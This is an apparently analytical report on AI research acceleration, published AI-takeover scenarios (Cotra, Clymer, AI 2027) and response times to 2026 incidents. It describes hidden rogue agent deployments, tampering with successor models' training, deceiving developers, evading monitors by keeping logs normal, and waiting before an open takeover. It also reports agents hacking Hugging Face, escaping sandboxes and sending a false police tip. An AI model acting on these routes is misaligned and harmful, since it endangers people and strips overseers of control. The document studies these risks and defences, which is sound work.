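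These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make the figures understate progress.

The time an agent saves a researcher grows faster than the agent's success rate. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the task by hand.

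| Agent's success rate | Average time the researcher spends | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Between March and October the success rate doubled, but the time saved in this example grew nearly fivefold. Agents that succeed less than about 17% of the time would waste more time than they save, which could be one reason years of steady improvement in AI had little visible effect on the pace of research until recently. If checking took two hours instead of half an hour, handing over the task would save time only at success rates above two thirds.

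Anthropic measures how much of its research Claude carries out from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, the share rose from close to zero in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those Claude already does, but companies normally automate the easiest work first.

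CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that, according to METR's interviews, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. So Claude can carry out a quarter of Anthropic's research work while people still make most of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

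### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report in May for its small sample, its broad questions and the way it framed them.

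Past experience also gave METR reason to doubt such answers. In a trial with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, according to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial is weak evidence about today's far more capable agents, and METR has had trouble repeating it. By February 2026, many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by then but could not say by how much.

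Other measures of Anthropic's work also give much larger numbers than the scores. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Anthropic has also published a count of the code its engineers produce, but says this count almost certainly overstates the true gain.

| Measure | Size of the gain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code after a model improves it | about 52-fold in April 2026, from about threefold in May 2025 | Everything except one kind of task |
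| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | 12-fold | Delays elsewhere in the company |
| Code per engineer | 8-fold, in the second quarter of 2026 | The quality of the code, and work other than coding |
| Progress in test scores | 1.9-fold | Work that is hard to grade |

Averaging could explain much of the gap between the second and last rows. If the tasks that fill half of a researcher's week go 12 times as fast and the rest go at their old pace, the week's work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Poll respondents may be thinking mainly of the tasks that sped up.

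But some large personal speed-ups could be real. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argued that if researchers produce eight times as much code, and it is as good and as concise as before, then coding agents alone make them more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding definition of "productive". A fourfold gain means that the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

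Cotra used a similar definition and worked backwards from METR's result. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of more computing power for training and because of better software. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.
2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, making labour nine times as fast only triples the pace, since √9 = 3.
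3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that the gain would have to be about tenfold by now.

Her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold figure from the polls. She compares it to researchers living in a time bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and says Anthropic probably could not have matched it however many people it hired. The agreement between the two figures is less impressive when METR's uncertainty is included in the same formula. The table leaves out the third step.

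| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

Almost any answer to the poll would have fitted some value in METR's range, so the polls add little to the evidence that progress has doubled. But if it has, the employees are probably exaggerating much less than METR's 2025 trial would suggest.

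### What a doubled pace says about takeoff speed

METR found nothing resembling a takeoff within hours. Anthropic's staff received improved models every month or two, and people chose what to build. Yudkowsky would have expected this, since the jump he describes begins when an AI can do the research without people. METR's findings therefore do not rule out such a jump, but they give no evidence that the time between improved models would shrink from months to hours once AI could work independently.

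The case for a burst lasting months has become stronger, though how much stronger is disputed. Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving continued, the ten years of progress after that first step would take just under a year. At a steady twofold pace they would take five years, which is closer to the view that the burst would last years.

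In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who helped build Forethought's simulation, writes that he now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Small gains in AI ability had evidently produced large gains in research labour, which makes continued acceleration more plausible. But extra labour could still lead to fewer additional discoveries when the company runs short of chips for experiments.

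METR's result does count against the most pessimistic estimates of that shortage. Cotra's calculation requires software to have improved three times as fast, which would be impossible if labour and experiments were such poor substitutes for each other that even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. A ceiling of five or six times the old speed would still fit the data. A ceiling of twice the old speed would also fit if overall progress has really sped up by a factor of 1.4, because software would then have to improve only 1.8 times as fast.

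A doubling also does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. If Cotra's tenfold gain in labour built up over the roughly 29 points that Anthropic's models gained in a year, each point made researchers about 8% faster. That is about half the gain per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated a self-sustaining loop needs. Davidson adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he does not think people could handle that either.

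Anthropic's next models should show whether the pace is still rising. If it stays the same, the next 29 points will take another year, but if it doubles again they will take six months. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, which would mean it is still accelerating. However, the error bars on the scores are wide enough that a single straight line, meaning a constant pace, could also fit them. Further gains are also getting harder to measure because Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the tests.

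## From capable software to control over people and resources

Faster research would bring very capable AI sooner, but that AI would still have to gain unbreakable control of computers, money, institutions and people. In published accounts of a takeover, this takes anywhere from a few months to several years. The accounts differ mainly in how much people have already handed over to the AI and whether it has any reason to hurry.

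### Three published sequences

Ajeya Cotra set out the most recent sequence in August 2026, after helping to investigate a July incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Her sequence begins with a rogue deployment inside an AI company. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents might already be able to set up a lasting one, and quite likely could within six months unless security improved dramatically.

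In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to an event listing on Meetup, it reached the milder conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not avoid detection indefinitely.

In Cotra's later stages, the company trains a new model every few weeks and hands over more of its research to AI as quickly as it can. A hidden group of 100 to 10,000 agents could recruit each new model, or tamper with its training to make it loyal. The group would then become more capable without doing the research itself. It would gradually gain control of the company and its future models. Governments and armies would by then depend on those models, which could give the group control of weapons and armed forces. The six months covers only the first stage, and Cotra gave no dates for the others.

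*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, tells a more violent story that starts in February 2025. Clymer calls it his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect progress to be so fast. His fictional AI, U3, hides its aims while its makers improve it, then secretly takes control of their data centres. It provokes a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases.

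In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 takes the longest route to control. It wins the trust of the American government, directs the construction of factories and robots, and lets people appear to be in charge until it no longer needs them.

| Stage | Cotra | Clymer | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI works secretly against the company | Possible within about six months of August 2026 | From late 2025 | From September 2027 |
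| It wins over later models | A new model every few weeks, with no total given | U3 carries its aims from version to version | About two months, until Agent-5 in November 2027 |
| It controls the company's computers | No date | March 2026 | By mid-2028 |
| It gains power outside the company | No date | About four months | About two years |
| It takes over openly | No date | Mid-2026 to January 2027 | Mid-2030 |
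| Robots can replace human workers | No date | 2031 | Before the open takeover |

Clymer's exact dates for the war and the first illnesses conflict by about a month, but both fall in the middle of 2026.

The most important difference is in the last two rows, where U3 attacks first and then rebuilds industry using human survivors as workers, while Agent-5 builds industry before it attacks. U3 has to hurry because other AI systems are growing more capable, and some are already warning people about it. Agent-5 makes a deal with its only serious rival, a Chinese AI that also has aims of its own.

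### Why an AI might wait

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, about two and a half years before the open takeover. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained this gap in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview published in August 2026. He said the AI would lose very little by waiting, because the few galaxies that each year of delay puts out of reach are a negligible share of the resources it could eventually have, though some people argue that this loss would make it hurry. The main risk of waiting is that people might take back control, and the AI knows by then that this is extremely unlikely. It uses the time to make sure it can survive without people. Lifland admitted that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact length of the gap.

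He put the point of no return in late 2027, so people lose their chance to prevent the takeover years before they can see it. Kokotajlo had argued in 2020 that this earlier date is the one that matters, and using it makes the timelines of the two fictional stories more similar. In Clymer's story, the point of no return comes about five months after AI does nearly all of the company's programming, and the open takeover is complete after about 15 months. In *AI 2027*, the same steps take about nine months and more than three years.

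Real companies may take longer to get from automated programming to the point of no return. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still make most of the important research decisions.

Waiting is riskier for Cotra's hidden agents than for Agent-5, which everyone trusts. If the company has a 10% chance of discovering them each month, they have a 53% chance of staying hidden for six months, 28% for a year and 2% for three years. But if better models help them hide, so that the monthly risk halves every three months, their chance is 56% for a year and about 54% indefinitely. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but doubts that taking twice as long would necessarily expose the agents. Whether extra time protects people therefore depends on whether detection improves as quickly as the agents' ability to hide.

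Competition also affects how long an AI can wait. Lifland said that he and his co-authors now expect several companies to remain close competitors, unlike in their story. An AI that waits may lose its chance to a rival with different aims. But he also suggested that people could use the rival systems to look for rogue ones, which would make it riskier for an AI to move too early.

Lifland also explained why an AI might prefer to stay inside its company. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped system would probably improve more slowly than the systems still inside. If people noticed the escape, they would unite against it. An AI that stays can keep using the company's chips and may gradually take over the company's strategic decisions. He saw a stronger case for escape if the AI could not make its successor share its aims, because the company would soon replace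 the AI anyway.

U3 does most of its work in the company's data centres, but it also gathers computing power equal to about 10,000 high-end chips elsewhere, which it uses to earn money and communicate with people. Sable uses about 20 times that many chips on its first night.

### Factories, laboratories and power stations

Many of the things an AI would need to stop depending on people take time to make, however fast it thinks. In Clymer's story, U3 thinks at least 100 times as fast as a human expert, but it needs four months to develop its first weapon because many experiments take days. Four months at that speed is more than 30 years of thinking. Simulations replace some of the experiments, but U3 still has to wait for the rest.

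Factories take longer. Even the fastest-growing countries have only sometimes doubled their economies in less than ten years. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent planners could do much better by converting existing factories, as many countries did during the Second World War. In its scenario, special economic zones where governments have waived most regulations produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, but it grows faster because they can buy from the rest of the world.

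The number of robots the AI would have by mid-2030 depends heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from production of a million robots a month at the end of 2028.

| Time for robot production to double | Robots built over the next 18 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | about 32 million |
| 6 months | about 61 million |
| 3 months | about 270 million |
| 2 months | about 1.5 billion |

More than three billion people work today, so even the fastest case would not provide a robot for each of them. Agent-5 might need far fewer robots than that, since they can work all day and the AI would not have to feed or house anybody. Nobody knows how many robots a self-sufficient industry would require, and the date of the takeover in *AI 2027* depends heavily on that number.

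The estimate of one year comes from a comparison with car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison probably makes copying an economy look too easy. A car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other companies, so a self-sufficient economy would have to reproduce those companies' factories too. *AI 2027* also points out that insects can double their numbers in weeks and bacteria in hours. These examples show that physics allows very fast growth, but they are little help in estimating how soon an AI could design machines that achieve it.

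An AI that attacked before it could support itself would destroy much of what it relied on. A reader of Clymer's story objected that the surviving 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running, so the AI, U3, would soon stop working. In the story, however, U3 has already hidden batteries, chips and machinery in bases on every major continent, and has protected the people it wants as workers. Industry then recovers quickly, but robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031.

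These delays apply mainly to an AI that tries to operate without people. An AI that could keep people working for it could use existing factories and power stations. U3 relies on survivors in this way, and Lifland also mentioned that an AI could attack before it was self-sufficient and bargain with the survivors.

### Acting through people

Software without a body can still get physical work done by persuading people, paying them or using authority they have given it. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours between them and produces evidence that it deserves their trust. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 can also advise most senior officials at the same time,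 which human lobbyists cannot do, and most of those officials already want to believe that it is safe.

An AI can get many tasks done by paying people instead of persuading them. U3 earns money through remote work and financial trades, then uses it to found companies with real employees and boards. The staff believe they are working on a medical treatment. In *AI 2027*, people move to the special economic zones for very high wages and build factories under the AI's instructions. Neither group has to want an AI takeover or know that one is happening.

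The policy researcher Andrea Castagna, quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, objected that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have developed over decades. This is a strong objection to a takeover within days of a breakthrough, because officials would have to connect the AI to their systems, learn to use it and change their procedures. It is a weaker objection to a takeover that takes several years. Cotra expects companies and armies to make these changes themselves to keep up with competitors, and *AI 2027* assumes the same of the American and Chinese governments.

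People can also withdraw authority they have delegated to an AI. A bank can freeze an account, and a minister can stop taking an AI's advice. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it continues to work through them. Its position becomes secure when people no longer want to withdraw its authority or can no longer run their institutions without it, which could happen without any new robots.

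People could also lose control without superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this can happen with systems that do not surpass people in every field, if the systems operate on a large enough scale or have a role in important decisions. In an example from Kokotajlo's 2020 essay, AI is good at almost nothing except persuasion. Rival political groups use it so effectively that public debate breaks down, and it becomes impossible to get governments or AI companies to take the risks seriously. People then lose their chance to prevent a later takeover before any AI has taken control.

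The less capable an AI is, the more a takeover would depend on the power people have already given it. An AI with no permissions or allies would need extraordinary abilities to seize power, while one that already ran a country's power grid, payments and weapons might need only ordinary competence. Cotra's hidden agents are somewhere in between. They don't need to be capable of a takeover at first, provided they can stay hidden until the company builds models that are.

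### Software that spread in minutes

Past failures show how quickly software can act when it does not have to wait for people. In January 2003, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a fix the previous year. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, a fast worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours to reach the same number.

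The Slammer worm slowed down because it filled the networks with its own traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Network operators began blocking the traffic within an hour, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

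Financial software has caused damage almost as quickly. On 6 May 2010, a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts without regard to price. US regulators concluded that this triggered the "flash crash", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that American shares lost $862 billion in 20 minutes.

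On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital made its software send more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the US market regulator, the SEC (2013). An internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy (*Los Angeles Times*, "Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine", 2013).

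None of these programs gained lasting control, partly because none of them could use what it had reached. Slammer was written only to spread. Knight's software bought several billion dollars' worth of shares, but they belonged to the firm, and the program had no way to use them. A system with aims of its own might have used the same access to gather money or information.

Other safeguards also survived. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange acted as fast as the trading did. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. Prices recovered, in what Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) described as a sell-off and rebound. The exchanges and their rules were still in place, so people could resume trading and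 investigate the crash.

People could also remove the faulty software without much disruption. Operators could block Slammer because it used a type of connection that almost nothing important needed. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the same connections as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Blocking an AI that ran a company's research or a government's payments would carry that risk from the start. In Clymer's story, U3 estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean the company's systems, and it expects the company to refuse because competitors are so close behind.

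Slammer also exposed itself by continuing to spread. Moore and colleagues think that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and people might never have found many of the infected machines. Even a program of 376 bytes could therefore have stayed on thousands of computers. But it could not have changed its behaviour when people responded, made anyone depend on it or stopped people from replacing the machines.

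Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four steps that each need their own evidence: the first failure, its spread, the failure to stop it, and the loss of any chance to recover. The Slammer worm went through the first three steps within minutes but never came close to the fourth. Past failures are therefore good evidence that a capable AI could spread faster than people could react, but very weak evidence about how long it would take to make its control permanent.

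### When takeoff and takeover happen at different speeds

How long an AI takeover takes depends on how much the AI still has to build. Suppose a takeover requires 100 days of planning at human speed and 400 days of building. An AI that plans a thousand times as fast as people would still need just over 400 days. If people have already built three quarters of what it needs, for their own purposes, the total falls to about 100 days. If they have built all of it and put the AI in charge, only the planning remains, which takes about two and a half hours.

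A fast takeoff can therefore lead to a slow takeover if the AI becomes superintelligent before it has much influence outside its company. Astral Codex Ten separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Better software might overcome the first kind within months while the second remained. *AI 2027* follows this pattern. Superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, and the open takeover comes two and a half years after that.

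The long second stage helps people only if they realise what is happening and are still willing to act. In *AI 2027* they do not, because Agent-5 improves their lives and appears loyal, and each year without a disaster makes them trust it more. Even so, the AI needs permission to build factories, expand into new areas and supply weapons to the armed forces. A real government with doubts could refuse any of these permissions, but only while it could still get honest information and carry out its decision without the AI's help.

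A takeover could be fast even if AI improves slowly, as long as people keep giving it more responsibility. Suppose that over ten years it comes to manage most companies, power grids and military equipment, and that everything works well. It might then take control without a great leap in ability. A shared fault, or a crisis in which the systems stopped obeying people, could be enough, as in Christiano's account of many systems failing at once. The takeover might last only days because the AI would already have everything it needed.

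Whether such a sudden loss became permanent would depend on whether people could still run essential services without AI. A country that kept trained staff, manual controls and separate communications might recover within weeks, as financial markets recovered from the flash crash within a day. If a country had closed its control rooms and dismissed their operators, it would have to rebuild the rooms and train new staff while the AI controlled the systems it needed for that work.

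## How quickly people notice and respond

Whether a takeover is fast or slow depends on how quickly people can respond. If an AI needs a month to reach the point where it can't be shut down, its operators have enough time if they can find it and shut it down in a day, but not if they take three months to notice it. The response time is the total time people take to notice a problem, trace its cause, decide what to do and stop it, so being able to switch off a system within an hour helps a company little if it takes two months to notice the problem. Incidents in 2026 provide real durations for each step.

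### Noticing a problem and finding its source

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contained the attack and called the FBI before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

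OpenAI gave the remaining dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert led it to investigate on 19 July, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore learned that its own agents were responsible nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face saw the attack quickly but did not know whose system it was, and OpenAI, which had the records that could identify the agents, was not looking for an attack.

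OpenAI might have acted much earlier. One of its teams saw troubling behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI took about eight weeks to act after those first signs. The company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). People familiar with its methods told Reuters that it often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

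Less dramatic behaviour can go unnoticed for longer. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might have seen a suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and took another nine days to tell the police. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

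The longest known delay in detection was about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. SecurityWeek reports that the company had already scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but the scan missed a separate batch, which staff came across while preparing material for METR. Companies also can't count on victims to notice, since two of the three organisations affected by the incidents found in the scan had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to CyberScoop.

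### Deciding and stopping

People can stop a test quickly once they notice a problem. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing OpenAI models, detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of the alarm. That hour doesn't include any time the activity went unnoticed.

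Software can respond faster still. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts events into categories. It watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly reach the internet. When it detects this, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for a human decision. But the classifier can block only what it recognises, and it probably would not have caught the Philadelphia tip, since that model was supposed to be on the internet.

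Decisions that affect a company's plans take longer, but companies have made several. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and delayed its main training runs. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, until the company had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). By late August it was delaying the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning after an agent reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated, Cybernews reports.

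Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations while it reviewed its records. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

These halts show that companies will accept delays to their most valuable projects, but they were easier than what a takeover might require. The companies were stopping tests, training runs and unreleased models on computers they controlled, and no customer or government depended on any of them. OpenAI's September incident came after it announced new safeguards in August, so a quick halt had not fixed the underlying problem.

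Governments were slower to respond. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the White House and six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations. President Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early October he gave a new task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027, more than six months after the disclosure.

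But the same government reacted within a day to a narrower problem. On 9 October, Anthropic told the task force about the false tip and other misuse of government websites. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that officials said that day that AI companies must notify the people affected by such incidents and fix the problem. Officials demanded immediate reports but specified no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

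### Reporting deadlines

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The table uses the text of SB 53 from CounselStack, a legal research site, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code.

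| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
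| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The EU and California deadlines both run from when the company discovers the incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from the developer's discovery of it. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day limit even though the model had sent the tip 81 days earlier. These deadlines therefore shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure.

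SB 53 also leaves out many incidents that would be useful warnings. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (CounselStack). California said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (Goodwin, 2025, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*).

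OpenAI has since asked California to also require companies to monitor advanced models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Unlike a shorter deadline, this monitoring could help companies notice an incident sooner.

### Do early incidents give usable warning?

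People who expect gradual change predict that small failures will come before large ones, and 2026 has produced many small failures. One company's failure has also led others to find problems that they might otherwise have missed for months. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which it called a "warning shot", *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents from Anthropic's own records and encouraged other companies to do similar reviews. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

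Companies reconstructed the 2026 incidents from their own logs, and the main problem was that nobody had read the right logs in time. More monitoring can fix that, but it would help much less against a system that understood the monitoring and could keep its logs looking normal. Cotra, who expects rogue agents to hide inside an AI company, therefore has reason to doubt that companies will still be able to reconstruct incidents this way.

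Nobody can tell from the known incidents how many others people have missed. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents the company eventually reported from those tests. It missed the fourth because a batch of records had been left out by mistake. A model deliberately hiding its behaviour could cause the same gap, and people outside the company couldn't tell the two causes apart.

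The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved different models. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while an older one recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking them. This difference might mean that Anthropic's training is working, or that newer models are better at recognising when misbehaviour would have consequences, which would be much less reassuring. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

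Christiano's argument about weaker systems also applies to deception. AI that hides its behaviour badly should come before AI that hides it well, so people should catch some of the early attempts. The caught attempts would be the most valuable warnings. But if a company responds by training the model until the company's monitors find nothing, it may have removed only the bad behaviour the monitors could detect.

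Developers could test how long warnings will remain useful by having a capable model plant forbidden actions in a company's logs and try to disguise them, then recording what share the monitors find and how long this takes. They would repeat the test with each new model doing the hiding. A lack of real incidents would be good evidence of safety if the monitors kept finding nearly all the planted actions within hours, but very weak evidence if they found fewer each time.

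Late warnings also become less useful as AI improves. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, it had moved on to newer models, which had caused other incidents. If companies trained new models every few weeks, a warning that took seven months to arrive would be about a model many generations old.

### Calls to slow development

According to Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies warned publicly in September 2026 that they might be losing control of their systems, and some called for a coordinated slowdown. With a slowdown, AI would improve less while people respond to a problem. If OpenAI needs nine days to trace an intrusion and AI improves at half the speed, the system's owners fall only half as far behind in that time. A slowdown would help most if companies also used the extra time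 to notice problems sooner.

Some people distrust the motives behind such warnings. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of stoking fear to obtain rules that would favour his company. Albergotti (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025) described Sacks as seeing gradual improvements in a competitive market, but thought that Clark and others at Anthropic were sincere. Police and other outside organisations have confirmed some of the incidents since then, which makes it hard to argue that companies invented the danger. But companies could still use a real danger to argue for rules that hurt smaller competitors.

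Another objection is that governments do not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report supports SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This is a sensible way to learn which rules work if the dangerous period lasts years, but if it lasts months, the evidence could arrive too late to inform decisions.

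The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain has generally favoured dealing with problems as they arise, and he credits that approach with making the internet and Wikipedia possible. He told the Gazette that he was much less certain of it for AI. He thought there might be ways to reverse course after AI began improving itself, but that people might refuse to use them because they would lose so many benefits. This is a reason to decide on the conditions for a halt before the benefits arrive.

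A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground to its competitors. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, doubted that companies racing to release the best models would invest enough in security without government oversight. The September accord leaves most oversight to the companies themselves. Firms do sometimes stop anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but those halts were short or covered only part of each company's work.

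### Response times under the three views

The table shows how far AI could advance while people responded. The weeks column uses the earlier example of a three-week takeoff, in which a system's ability doubles about every two days. In the months column, three years of progress happen in four months, as in about 40% of Forethought's simulations. In the years column, progress stays at twice its earlier pace.

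| Response | Time taken | Weeks: growth in the system's ability | Months: progress at the earlier pace | Years: progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute contains a test after detecting a problem | 1 hour | 1% | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| SB 53's urgent deadline | 24 hours | 1.4-fold | 9 days | 2 days |
| EU deadline for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 5-fold | 6 weeks | 10 days |
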